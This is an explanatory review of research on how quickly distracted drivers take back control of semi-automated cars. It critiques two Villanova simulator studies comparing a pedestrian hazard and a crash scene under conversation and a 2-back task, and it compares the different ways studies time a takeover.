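# How long distracted drivers take to resume control of a semi-automated car, and how the triggering event changes it

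## Handing control from car to driver

A semi-automated car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for stretches, but relies on the driver to take over in situations it cannot handle. A driver might be ten minutes into such a stretch, talking to a colleague on a hands-free call with her eyes mostly on the road and her hands in her lap, when a warning tone sounds because a person has walked into the lane some way ahead and stopped. She stops talking, works out what the tone is about, reaches for the wheel and brakes.

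Researchers call the tone a takeover request. The person in the road is the triggering event, the hazard that made the car hand back control. Takeover time runs from the tone to the driver's first movement of the wheel or a pedal, although definitions vary. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 129 studies of it in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. The mean times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72, according to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. In one experiment near the bottom of the range, drivers had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds. Drivers at the top of the range had a 60-second countdown and evidently felt no need to hurry. Because the times vary so much, any estimate of takeover time must specify what the driver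 was doing and what was in the road.

### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5, and Levels 2 and 3 are relevant here. At Level 2, partial automation, the car handles steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to step in at once. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car also watches the road, so the driver may read or watch a film but must stay available to take control on request.

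The purpose of a takeover request depends on the level of automation. A Level 3 driver watching a film may learn of a pedestrian only from the request tone, while a Level 2 driver should have seen the pedestrian already and may get no tone at all. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted takeover time from the request in some studies and from the appearance of the hazard in others.

"Semi-automated" covers both Level 2 and Level 3 cars, and research tends to blur the two. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment at Villanova University that combined each of two hazards, a pedestrian and a crash scene, with conversation and with a memory task. The paper starts from drivers who must monitor the automation, as in Level 2, but its simulated car spoke a request before each hazard ("Please take control of the vehicle..."), which is closer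 to how a Level 3 car works. This doesn't invalidate the experiment, but anyone reusing a takeover time should check whether the driver was monitoring throughout or was allowed not to.

### What drivers can buy in late 2026

Semi-automated cars are mostly Level 2. In China, 70.5 per cent of new passenger vehicles had Level 2 functions by July, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is also Level 2 despite its name, and the driver is responsible for the car at all times, as TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* explains. Germany objected that the name was misleading, and in October *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla now sells the system there as Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla still uses the old name in the United States.

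Hands-free driving is a second source of confusion, because a driver may let go of the wheel and still have to watch the road. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) describes one hands-on system and one hands-free system. MB.Drive Assist Pro drives from address to address through city streets, but the driver must supervise it with hands on the wheel. Hands-Free Highway Assist takes over completely on approved highways at up to 85 miles an hour. *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech* (Bierenkoven) reports that selected Californian owners get early access in December 2026 and the rest of the United States follows in spring 2027. British drivers can already take their hands off the wheel on the motorway.

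Level 3 has become less available, at least in Europe and America. Mercedes won German approval for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, at the end of 2021. Drivers using it could watch videos or play games, but only on congested highways, in daylight and good weather, and where Mercedes had detailed maps, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The same article reports that Mercedes has dropped the option from the new S-Class and the revised EQS. BMW has left Level 3 off the facelifted 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing it, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026).

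China, by contrast, is slowly introducing Level 3 cars. Regulators there approved the first two models in December 2025, and a pilot fleet has been running since January on designated routes, including the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport. General Motors plans an eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

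For now, the typical driver of a semi-automated car has a duty to watch the road and very little else to do. Watching a film would breach that duty, but a driver can keep their eyes on the road during a hands-free call. Mental distraction is therefore the kind that a Level 2 driver can most easily slip into while appearing to obey the rules.

### From the tone to the brake pedal

The driver on her call first has to notice the request, and look up if her eyes have strayed. Then she has to understand the scene by picking out the person, realising that the person has stopped, and checking whether the next lane is free. She chooses between braking and steering round. At some point she moves her hands to the wheel and her foot to the brake, and finally she brakes or steers.

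It is tempting to add these steps up, but some of them overlap. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, proposed a model with two tracks. On one track the driver gets hands and feet into position, a state they call motor readiness. On the other she takes in the scene and settles on an action. They borrowed the reasoning from threaded cognition, a theory of multitasking in which two activities can run at once without interference unless they need the same perceptual, mental or motor resource. Reaching for a wheel and judging a pedestrian's intentions need different ones. Simplified into a formula, the model comes to this:

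takeover time ≈ noticing + the longer of (moving hands and feet) and (looking, understanding, choosing) + acting

Drivers move their hands and feet into position while they look at the road and decide what to do, so the takeover time depends on whichever takes longer. This can hide some of the effect of distraction. In the experiments that Zeeb and colleagues reviewed, all from before 2015, drivers looked at the road in under a second, touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds and had a foot on the brake after about 1.5. If the hands and feet need 1.5 seconds and the looking and thinking need 1.1 (the second figure is invented for this example), a phone call that adds 0.3 seconds of thinking doesn't delay the takeover, and one that adds 0.6 delays it by only 0.2. If the driver already had her hands on the wheel and her foot over the pedal, the second call would delay it by the full 0.6.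 Two laboratories could therefore distract their drivers equally and report different delays because the drivers' hands and feet started in different positions.

To test which track usually finishes last, Zeeb and colleagues put 89 drivers in Daimler's moving-base simulator, where they worked on a visually demanding task while the car followed an SUV down a highway. The first two takeovers were easy, each with 12 seconds to spare. In the third, the SUV swerved out of the lane at the last moment and revealed a broken-down vehicle, while a convoy on the left kept drivers from steering around it. If the driver did nothing, the car would hit the vehicle 4.9 to 6.6 seconds after the takeover request. The researchers had sorted the drivers into high, medium and low risk by how they had divided their glances between road and task. High-risk drivers got their hands and feet into position as quickly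 as everyone else, but they reacted late and more often did the wrong thing.

The researchers concluded that takeover time depends more on thinking than on moving. This fits experiments from 2016 and 2019, cited by Liang and colleagues, in which the time to reach motor readiness barely changed from one takeover scenario to another. But the 2015 result is limited evidence about phone calls, because the task was visual and the drivers were grouped by their own habits. The high-risk drivers may therefore have differed from the others in ways unrelated to where they looked.

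A purely mental task should not delay several of the steps, because the driver is already facing the road and has nothing to put down. It could delay noticing the request, especially if she is listening to somebody else, as well as understanding the scene and choosing what to do. This prediction follows from Multiple Resource Theory, which Azimi and colleagues take from the psychologist Christopher Wickens. In this theory, people have several partly separate mental capacities, including those for seeing, hearing and thinking, and two tasks interfere to the extent that they use the same ones. However, a driver may brake by reflex and work out the reason afterwards, in which case her takeover time would look normal and any harm would appear later in the manoeuvre.

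### Losing track of the road

In those seconds, the driver needs situation awareness, Mica Endsley's term for perceiving what is around, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. People update this picture constantly when they drive by hand, because steering depends on it, but they can let it lapse when the car is driving. Researchers describe a driver in that state as "out of the loop", meaning less aware of the situation and slower to respond when it changes.

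A secondary task can put a driver in this state, but so can long passive monitoring, which wears down vigilance by itself. In a takeover study, drivers in the "no task" condition have been sitting behind the wheel of a self-driving car with nothing to do but wait, so a driver on a call is not being compared with a fully attentive one.

Whatever state the driver is in, she has to finish taking over within the time budget, the interval between the request and the collision or system limit. The limit can be an obstacle or, if the car depends on lane markings, a point where they fade out. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres every second, so a budget of seven seconds gives the driver a little under 200 metres of road. The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds uses up about 75 of those metres before the car begins to slow. Some cars brake gently while they wait, which gives the driver a little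 more time. Drivers with longer budgets also tend to take longer to respond.

### Eyes, hands and mind

Researchers usually divide distraction into three kinds. Visual distraction takes the eyes off the road, manual distraction occupies the hands, and cognitive distraction takes the mind off driving, even if the eyes and hands are free. Typing a message involves all three. Visual distraction is easy to observe. In a 2005 study of manual driving cited by Zeeb and colleagues, people reading an email or dialling a number spent 29 per cent of their viewing time on the centre of the road, compared with 80 per cent for undistracted drivers. Camera footage of the driver in the opening example would show far fewer signs of distraction.

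The evidence that distraction slows takeovers is also clearer for visual and manual tasks. Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies in three ways, and all three analyses linked handheld devices and visual tasks to longer takeover times. They did not list purely mental tasks among the consistent effects. Mental distraction may have little effect, or it may have an effect that studies before 2019 were poorly suited to detect.

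To study it, an experimenter needs a task that fills the mind and nothing else. A common choice is the 2-back task, in which a person hears a series of items and keeps responding according to the item heard two places earlier. In one version the person says that earlier item aloud. In another the person says whether the new item matches it. Here is a short run with digits, best tried with someone else reading the top row aloud, one digit every two seconds or so:

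| Digit heard | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, repeating version | – | – | 4 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Answer, matching version | – | – | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Each step is easy, but the task is a strain because the driver must repeatedly hold two digits in mind, answer, drop the older digit and take in the next, with no safe moment to stop. In conversation, by contrast, a driver who sees trouble ahead can go quiet. An experiment therefore has to check whether the task and conversation load a driver in the same way.

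In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose figures Liang and colleagues reproduce, young drivers in light traffic took over in 2.58 seconds on average with no task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. With no task in medium traffic, they took 3.32 seconds. The call added about 0.2 seconds and the busier road more than 0.7, while individuals differed from one another by around a second. Traffic density is only one feature of a scene, and very different from a person standing in the lane, but these results are a reason to ask both whether mental distraction lengthens the takeover and whether that effect depends on what triggered it.

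## An experiment with a pedestrian, a crash scene, conversation and a memory task

The Villanova researchers studied the effects of both distraction and the triggering event in the same 38 drivers. Each driver encountered the pedestrian and the crash scene three times, once with no task, once in conversation and once during a 2-back task. Because every driver experienced all six combinations, the researchers could compare each person's times across conditions, and no condition could have more slow drivers than another.

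The results appeared in two papers based on the same drives. *Steering through Time* (Hakiminejad, Azimi and colleagues, April 2026) reported takeover times and eye movements. A July paper from the same team covered what drivers did after their first input, along with workload ratings, skin and heart measurements and brain oxygenation. Read alone, the April paper gives the impression that conversation slows drivers down, while the July paper gives the impression that the event matters and the task hardly does.

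### The drives

The team recruited drivers through university mailing lists, flyers and word of mouth. The drivers were 27.8 years old on average, with 8.3 years of driving experience, and 21 of the 38 were men. They drove by hand for two minutes to get used to the simulator. The car then drove itself until it reached a set point on the road, where it played a spoken takeover request.

The voice did not mention any hazard. Its message is 15 words long and takes about five seconds to speak, but neither paper states whether takeover time started at the first word or the last. Five seconds is nearly twice the average takeover time in earlier studies, so the starting point could affect the measured times more than anything the experiment varied.

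In the pedestrian event, a person unexpectedly entered the road and stopped in the carriageway. In the crash event, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. The 2-back task was auditory. The April paper describes the conversation as a phone call, while the July paper describes it as natural, everyday in-car talk. Neither paper gives the topics or reports whether the other speaker stopped talking when the takeover request came.

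The simulator logged speed, lane position, steering and pedals. Drivers wore eye-tracking glasses, a wristband that measured pulse and skin conductance, and a forehead sensor for blood oxygenation. After each takeover they pulled over and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on mental workload. A power cut ended one session, and the team lost nine drivers' forehead recordings to a data-collection error.

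Many of the drivers had also worn the wristband for the preceding week and answered up to four short surveys a day. Much of the April paper is about whether such a week of monitoring is feasible. Some measures were stable traits. Differences between people accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in heart-rate variability during sleep, but only 15 per cent of the variation in self-rated sleep quality. The authors have not yet tested whether any of these measures predict how a person takes over control of the car.

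### Takeover time

Hakiminejad and colleagues measured takeover time from the takeover request. Drivers took longest when the pedestrian appeared while they were in conversation. The paper plots the times but has no table of them in seconds, so it gives no average that other researchers could reuse.

It does tabulate a p-value for every pair of conditions, and six conditions make 15 pairs. For each pair the authors used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether drivers' individual differences between two conditions lean consistently to one side. Fifteen tests give luck plenty of chances to produce a "significant" result, so the authors applied Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 15, the next smallest by 14, and so on. Nine of the pairs set a pedestrian condition against a crash-scene condition. These are their corrected p-values:

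| | Crash scene, no task | Crash scene, 2-back | Crash scene, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, no task | 0.0669 | 0.5702 | 0.3915 |
| Pedestrian, 2-back | 0.0057 | 0.0907 | 0.0199 |
| Pedestrian, conversation | 0.0153 | 0.5702 | 0.0057 |

Four of the nine p-values fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. The remaining six pairs compare two task conditions within the same event, and all are well above it. For the pedestrian, all three corrected p-values are 1.00. For the crash scene, they are 0.39 for conversation against 2-back and 0.65 for each task against no task.

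This is hard to reconcile with the paper's abstract and discussion. According to the abstract, takeover time differed by task type. According to the discussion, conversation generally delayed responses, especially in the pedestrian event, and the tasks made less difference in the crash scene. But the comparison the authors rely on most is between conversation in the pedestrian event and conversation in the crash scene (p = 0.0057). The event changes but the task doesn't, so this comparison can't show that conversation delayed responses.

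The Holm correction did not hide a delay either. Dividing the published p-values by Holm's multipliers gives roughly the uncorrected values. For the pedestrian, all three task comparisons must have been at 0.33 or higher before correction. For the crash scene, the comparisons of each task with no task were between 0.13 and 0.16, and the comparison of conversation with 2-back was just under 0.05. The slight evidence of a task effect therefore comes from the crash scene, which is the opposite of what the paper's discussion describes.

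The correction also affects the comparison between events. Before correction, the difference between pedestrian and crash scene was significant in all three task conditions, with p-values of about 0.0004 for conversation, 0.006 for no task and 0.009 for 2-back. After correction, it is significant only for drivers in conversation, but this doesn't show that conversation makes drivers more sensitive to the event. All three differences would have remained significant under Holm's correction if these had been the only planned comparisons. Choosing them after seeing the results is not quite legitimate, but they are the most obvious comparisons for a design with two events and three tasks.

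The difference between the two events therefore probably exists whatever the driver was doing. The authors did not test whether conversation enlarges it, which would require comparing each driver's pedestrian-minus-crash difference during conversation with the same driver's difference without a task. The slowest times in the plot are where a conversation effect would be expected, but the study does not show that conversation caused them.

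### From the first input to a cleared hazard

The July paper's main measure is execution duration, which starts where the April paper's measure ends. It runs from the moment the driver presses the brake or accelerator by more than 1 per cent, or turns the wheel by more than one degree, until the driver has cleared the hazard.

The authors estimated it with a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each driver a personal baseline. The model starts from one reference case, the pedestrian with no task, at 15.05 seconds. It then takes off 6.46 seconds for the crash scene and 0.43 for conversation, and adds 0.05 for 2-back. Two further terms allow the tasks to act differently in the crash scene: minus 0.51 seconds for conversation and plus 0.38 for 2-back. A driver in conversation at the crash scene therefore comes to 15.05 − 0.43 − 6.46 − 0.51 = 7.65 seconds. The same sum for each combination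 gives these averages:

| Execution duration (seconds) | No task | Conversation | 2-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 15.1 | 14.6 | 15.1 |
| Crash scene | 8.6 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

None of these numbers is a reaction time, so it is wrong to quote 15 seconds as the time a driver needs to respond.

The average time to resume control changes by six or seven seconds with the event, but by less than a second and a half with the task. The task effects are estimated imprecisely. For the pedestrian, the 95 per cent interval for the effect of conversation runs from 2.8 seconds shorter to 2.0 seconds longer, and the interval for the 2-back memory task runs from 2.4 seconds shorter to 2.5 seconds longer. The data are equally compatible with no distraction effect and with an effect of two seconds, in which time a car at 80 km/h covers 44 metres.

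The event effect is much larger than its uncertainty (4.1 to 8.9 seconds), but some of it may come from the definition of "cleared". A driver could clear a hazard by stopping before reaching it, by crossing the lane centreline in a lane change, or by passing it without doing either. These take different amounts of time even for equally competent drivers. Someone who brakes steadily from 80 km/h at 3.3 metres per second squared, about the average in the pedestrian event, needs nearly seven seconds to stop, whereas someone who steers out of a blocked lane has cleared the hazard once the car crosses the line.

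The braking counts suggest that drivers used different manoeuvres for the two events. Without a task, they made an average of 1.11 distinct braking actions for the pedestrian and 0.61 for the crash scene. At least 39 per cent of those crash-scene takeovers therefore contained no braking action by the authors' definition. Those drivers presumably steered around the wreck or drove past it. The July paper describes statistical models of drivers' first and final actions but reports no results from them, so the shares who stopped, changed lane or carried on remain unknown.

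The road layout could also add to the gap. Neither paper gives a time budget, or the distance between the request and the hazard that would let a reader calculate one. The July paper lists available response time among the things that differed between the events. At a constant 80 km/h, a car travels about 144 metres in 6.5 seconds. If the pedestrian stood that much further from the trigger point than the wreck did, the whole difference would appear even if drivers handled both events the same way, touching the controls at once and then driving up to the hazard.

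The authors prefer a psychological explanation. A pedestrian might move again, so the driver has to keep watching and finds it hard to commit to one action, whereas a wreck stays put and allows a simple plan. This explanation seems right but incomplete. Hazards that stay in one place probably are easier to respond to, but other factors also affect the measured times.

Other driving measures are consistent with this. Without a task, drivers braked at an average of 3.3 metres per second squared for the pedestrian and 2.1 for the crash scene, and their average speed during the manoeuvre was about 12 per cent higher at the crash scene. Speed and braking force also varied more with the pedestrian. These results could reflect hesitation around an unpredictable pedestrian, but they fit equally well with drivers simply stopping for the pedestrian and steering around the crash.

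The tasks did have some effects on driving in this experiment. In the crash scene, drivers who braked slowed by about 18 metres per second in total when they had no task, but by only 12 to 13 when they were talking or doing 2-back. With the pedestrian, drivers with a task slowed slightly more than those without one. Speed and braking were also steadier during conversation in the crash scene. It is unclear whether this smoother driving was safer, because a driver who brakes less for a wreck may be calm or may have failed to take it seriously, and the paper has no measure of safety margin that would distinguish the two. The team tested 14 such combinations of task and event across seven driving measures. Four were significant, three of them with p-values just above 0.02, and the team reports no correction across the measures.

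### One sample per second

According to the July paper, the simulator logged vehicle data once a second. If the April takeover times came from the same log, a driver who braked 2.1 seconds after the request and one who braked after 2.9 seconds would both be recorded at three seconds. A delay of 0.2 seconds, like the one Körber and colleagues found for phone calls, would not change the recorded time for four drivers in five. Averaging over many drivers recovers some of the lost detail, but 38 drivers is a small sample.

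The processing reduces the time resolution further. The researchers ran a five-sample filter over the speed trace, calculated acceleration from it, and smoothed the result over another five samples. At one sample per second, each window spans about five seconds, more than half of an average crash-scene manoeuvre. They also counted a braking action only if it lasted at least 100 milliseconds, which can't be measured with samples a second apart. Either the stated rate is a mistake or the fine detail of the braking results is unreliable. The six-second difference between events is large enough to be reliable despite the coarse logging, but the small task effects may not be.

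### Pedestrian first, crash scene second

The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, but the pedestrian always came before the crash scene. Drivers may have been quicker at the crash scene because they had just practised. Both papers acknowledge this, and the July paper adds that an alarming first event may have left drivers more alert for the second.

How much practice could have affected the results depends on the order of the takeovers, which the papers leave unclear. They describe six takeovers and three driving sessions, so each session most likely had one task and both events. In that case, the pedestrian events were the first, third and fifth takeovers and the crash scenes were the second, fourth and sixth, so the crash scenes came only one takeover later on average. If all three pedestrian events came first, the average gap would be three takeovers, and practice would be a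 much more serious rival explanation.

Under the more likely arrangement, a driver's second pedestrian event would come after the first crash scene, so the team could use its existing data to partly test whether practice explains the gap. If it does, execution duration should drop at the first crash scene and stay low at the second pedestrian event. If the duration rises again, something about the pedestrian event itself would be responsible. Neither paper reports the times by position in the sequence.

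Even a perfectly balanced order would leave a second problem, because the events also differed in motion, predictability, conspicuousness, urgency and available response time. The April paper puts some weight on emotion, calling the pedestrian event "emotionally salient", but the workload questionnaire gives that idea little support. Drivers without a task rated time pressure identically for the two events, and ratings of mental demand and frustration did not differ significantly either. The experiment compared two whole scenes, so it cannot show that the difference arose because one of them contained a person.

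### Workload measures that moved the wrong way

Drivers rated the takeovers as less demanding when they had been doing the 2-back task. The workload questionnaire therefore did not provide the manipulation check that an experiment on distraction needs, which is evidence that the task loaded participants as intended. For the pedestrian event, the average rating of mental demand fell from 3.9 without a task to 2.7 with 2-back, effort from 3.5 to 2.2, and frustration from 3.0 to 1.9. Drivers also thought they had performed better with 2-back, rating their performance 7.9 against 6.1 without a task. Conversation lowered the effort rating too, though only just significantly (p = 0.047).

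The skin measurements seemed to agree. Sweat glands respond to arousal, and each response causes a brief peak in the skin's electrical conductivity. In the automated stretch before the pedestrian, drivers averaged 4.9 peaks with no task, 3.0 during conversation and 2.0 during 2-back. The July paper interprets this as a weaker bodily response under load.

Most of the apparent drop in arousal probably reflects shorter recordings. The number of peaks fell during the tasks, but the paper's appendix shows no significant difference in peaks per minute (3.3 without a task, 3.6 during conversation and 2.7 during 2-back), so the recordings must have been shorter. Dividing the average count by the average rate suggests they lasted about 90 seconds without a task, 51 during conversation and 44 during 2-back. The stretches before the crash scene give almost the same lengths. These figures are rough because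 dividing two averages doesn't give the exact average length. The other skin measure that fell, the area under the curve, also grows with recording time. Average conductance and average response size, which don't grow with time, showed no task effect.

The brain measurements are even less consistent. The forehead sensor shines near-infrared light into the head and estimates how much oxygenated blood reaches the prefrontal cortex, which usually receives more during mental effort. Compared with the no-task pedestrian condition, oxygenation was lower for conversation with the pedestrian and for 2-back with the crash scene. It was not significantly lower for 2-back with the pedestrian or for conversation with the crash scene. A general effect of mental load should appear for the same task in both events. In April, Hakiminejad and colleagues had shown one driver's recording in which oxygenation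 rose during 2-back, as expected, and rose less during conversation. The team tightened its standard for an acceptable signal and changed its processing between the two papers, so that recording and the group result are not directly comparable.

Heart-rate variability, which usually falls under mental load, showed no overall effect of task or event. In a follow-up analysis of the crash scene alone, it was lower during 2-back than during conversation, which is the expected direction for a demanding memory task. But the values look odd. Variability averaged about 195 milliseconds in the simulator with no task, against 67 in the same project's recordings of sleep, when it should be comparatively high. The filter discarded a stretch only if the interval between beats jumped by more than 2.5 seconds, so many missed beats could have gone undetected.

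Eye movements give the clearest evidence that a task affected drivers. Drivers in conversation held their gaze on one spot for shorter periods than drivers with no task, both before the pedestrian (p = 0.0032) and before the crash scene (p = 0.0065). The difference between conversation and 2-back was even clearer. Hakiminejad and colleagues interpret the short fixations as fragmented attention, but they did not analyse where drivers were looking, and drivers quickly scanning the road would also have short fixations.

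### Was doing nothing the harder task?

The July paper offers two explanations for the combined ratings, skin and brain results. The first is that monitoring an automated car is itself demanding, and a conversation or memory task may give the driver a focus that passive monitoring lacks. The paper even suggests that future cars might give idle drivers a light task.

In *Boring but Demanding* (2024), Mishler and Chen had 117 people watch a 45-minute driving video and press a key whenever an oncoming car crossed the centre line. Over the video, participants' responses slowed from 1.03 to 1.11 seconds and they missed more of these cars. One group also answered eight easy general-knowledge questions while watching, such as whether January is the first month of the year. That group detected 98.0 per cent of the cars that crossed, compared with 94.5 per cent for people who were asked no questions.

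This supports a weaker claim than the Villanova argument requires. Eight yes-or-no questions in 45 minutes are short breaks, whereas a 2-back task is continuous and fills working memory. Mishler and Chen point out that the secondary tasks found harmful in earlier research tend to be like the 2-back task. Rated workload did not differ significantly between their groups, although the average was lowest for the people who answered the general-knowledge questions.

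Timing is a bigger problem. McWilliams and Ward's *Underload on the Road* (2021) reviews earlier work and reports that vigilance declines mostly in the first 15 minutes of a task and may not decline at all in short tasks. The Villanova stretches seem to have lasted between about 45 and 90 seconds. Drivers could become tense in that time while waiting for something to happen, but they could hardly tire. And if drivers without a task were tense, their skin should have produced more peaks per minute, which it did not.

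The second explanation is that drivers expected a takeover and neglected the assigned task to watch the road. Neither paper reports 2-back scores, which would be the obvious way to check this. The researchers filmed the drivers partly to verify that they were doing the tasks, but they report no results from that either. For conversation, the eye-tracking is evidence against outright neglect, since talking changed how drivers looked at the scene. Neglect also doesn't explain why ratings were lower with the 2-back task than with no task. A driver who ignores the 2-back task and watches the road is in much the same position as a driver with no task, so the ratings should match.

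A third possibility is that drivers' ratings reflected relief at returning to ordinary driving after a minute of the digit task. They filled in the questionnaire after they had taken over and pulled to the side, and it asked about the whole preceding scenario, so relief may have influenced their answers. This is a guess, but the team could have tested it by asking for separate ratings of the task and the takeover.

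An experiment in China suggests that the Villanova pattern may not hold for automated driving in general. In *Impact of Multi-Dimensional Cognitive Demands on Takeover Performance, Physiological and Eye-tracking Measures*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 42 drivers with memory, arithmetic and spatial tasks, including 2-back. They varied the order of both tasks and events, gave drivers ten seconds' warning and logged the car's movements 60 times a second. Drivers who rated their load higher took longer to take over and had higher average skin conductance, as the usual theory predicts. The team measured skin conductance over the 120 seconds before every request, which avoids the problem of unequal recordings.

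The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues related takeover time to the workload rating each driver gave after the takeover. Drivers who had just handled a takeover badly may have rated it as harder for that reason. The study's events were also a motorway exit, an accident and a patch of fog, not a pedestrian. Wang and colleagues did agree with the July paper that the type of task made little difference to how well people drove after taking over.

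The near-zero task effects at Villanova aren't evidence that distraction is harmless, because the experiment lacked a working manipulation check. The 2-back task may have added to the drivers' mental load without slowing them, or it may barely have added to it. The difference between the events doesn't depend on that check. Execution duration was six to seven seconds longer for the pedestrian than for the crash scene under every task condition, and the uncorrected takeover times also differed between the events under all three. For young drivers who met these two scenes in this order in this simulator, the scene made a large difference to how long the whole takeover lasted. Any effect of talking or remembering digits was too small, or too poorly measured, to find.

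## Choosing what to time

The two Villanova papers report different parts of the same drives. One reports takeover time, which ends at the driver's first input, and the other reports execution duration, which starts at that input. Either could be described as "how long the driver took to resume control". Other laboratories use different start and end points, and that choice can change the measured time by more than being on a phone call does.

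### When the clock starts

BSI (2023), the British standards body, measures the time from the takeover request to a "significant intentional intervention" by the driver. Starting at the request makes sense if that is how the driver learns of the hazard, but not if the hazard is visible earlier. In a 2018 experiment that Zhang and colleagues left out of their analysis, the obstacle came into view three seconds before the request, so a driver could respond before timing began. They excluded 16 records for presenting two cues at different moments, because it was unclear which cue the driver was responding to.

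Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without being asked. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) therefore aligned 6,206 real-road takeovers to the moment the system disengaged. But in 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before that moment, though the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. Disengagement is therefore often a result of the driver's response and can't be the starting point for timing that response.

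A hazard can also be visible long before it is dangerous. A driver has no reason to brake for a person on the pavement until that person steps off it, or for a car ahead until it slows. For such events, the fairest point to start timing the driver's response is when the hazard becomes dangerous. A simulator can log that moment exactly, but on a real road someone has to judge it from video.

### When the clock stops

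Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and sorted their time measures into three stages. In the orientation stage, drivers notice the request and look up, and researchers time the first glance at the road. In the initialisation stage, drivers get ready and begin to act; 14 papers timed hands on the wheel or a foot on the pedal, 30 timed the moment the driver switched the automation off, and 25 timed the first manoeuvre. Only three papers timed a completed lane change, which belongs to the third stage, execution. The latest point at which timing could stop is when the car is being driven steadily. In a report on common concepts, ISO (2020), the international standards organisation, ends its model of a takeover there, with a fully stabilised vehicle.

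Papers use the names of these measures inconsistently. Cao and colleagues found that "reaction time" meant the time to the first manoeuvre in one paper and the time to put hands on the wheel in another. They proposed reserving "takeover time" for the interval from the request to the first conscious manoeuvre, and calling the time to switch-off "notification response time". The confusion persists in *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (2026), where "reaction time" ends at the first wheel movement or brake press and "takeover time" at two degrees of steering. By those definitions, a driver who braked to a stop without steering would have a reaction time but no takeover time.

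Whether the triggering event appears to affect takeover time can depend on where the timing stops. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) had 30 drivers press a button to take over while following another car. Drivers pressed it 3.12 seconds after the request on average, then took another 3.89 seconds to steer by more than two degrees or press a pedal past 10 per cent. (Peng and colleagues call this second interval "takeover control time", which at Villanova means the time from the request to the first input.) What the car ahead was doing did not significantly affect the time to the button press, but it did affect the second interval, which averaged 5.29 seconds when that car held its speed and 2.73 when it braked at 4 metres per second squared.

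### What a threshold lets through

Most researchers stop timing when the driver has moved a pedal or the steering wheel by a set amount. In the papers that Cao and colleagues compared, that amount ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036 to 10 per cent of brake travel. The most common rule was 2 degrees or 10 per cent.

The Villanova thresholds (one degree of steering, 1 per cent of brake or throttle) are high enough to exclude sensor noise, but a driver can turn the wheel by a degree just by taking hold of it, and a foot resting on the brake can press it by 1 per cent. A driver who presses the throttle may be keeping up speed and may not have seen the hazard. With a two-degree steering threshold, a small correction within the lane still counts as a response. A threshold of 10 degrees excludes most such corrections but misses some real responses, because a gentle lane change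 at motorway speed can take less steering than that. Requiring 10 per cent of brake travel excludes the resting foot, but stabbing the pedal to switch off the automation still counts as a response, and early, light braking is recorded late or not at all.

Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, found that drivers often touched the wheel or pressed the brake without taking evasive action. They therefore treated whether a driver had acted and when as separate questions. For braking, they found the first peak above 4 on a brake-effort scale of 0 to 450, traced the signal back to when the pedal started to move, and checked each case by hand against the car's speed and deceleration. This method takes more work than a fixed threshold and leaves some room for judgement, but it times the action from its start and doesn't count a foot resting steadily on the pedal as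 braking.

### One takeover timed seven ways

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the driver on her hands-free call is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when the request sounds, with a pedestrian 140 metres ahead. The pedestrian came into view at the kerb two seconds before the request and stepped into the lane half a second before it. The driver looks up 0.7 seconds after the request. At 1.4 seconds she takes hold of the wheel, which turns it by 1.2 degrees. At 1.9 seconds she rests her foot on the brake, pressing it by 2 per cent, while she works out whether the pedestrian will move. At 3.4 seconds she starts braking properly, and the pedal passes 10 per cent 0.1 seconds later. She slows at 3 metres per second squared and stops at 10.1 seconds, about five metres short of the pedestrian.

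| Clock starts | Clock stops | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Eyes on the road | 0.7 |
| Request | Wheel past 1°, or brake or throttle past 1% | 1.4 |
| Request | Wheel past 2°, or brake past 10% | 3.5 |
| Pedestrian steps into the lane | Proper braking begins | 3.9 |
| Pedestrian comes into view | Proper braking begins | 5.4 |
| Wheel past 1° | Car stopped | 8.7 |
| Request | Car stopped | 10.1 |

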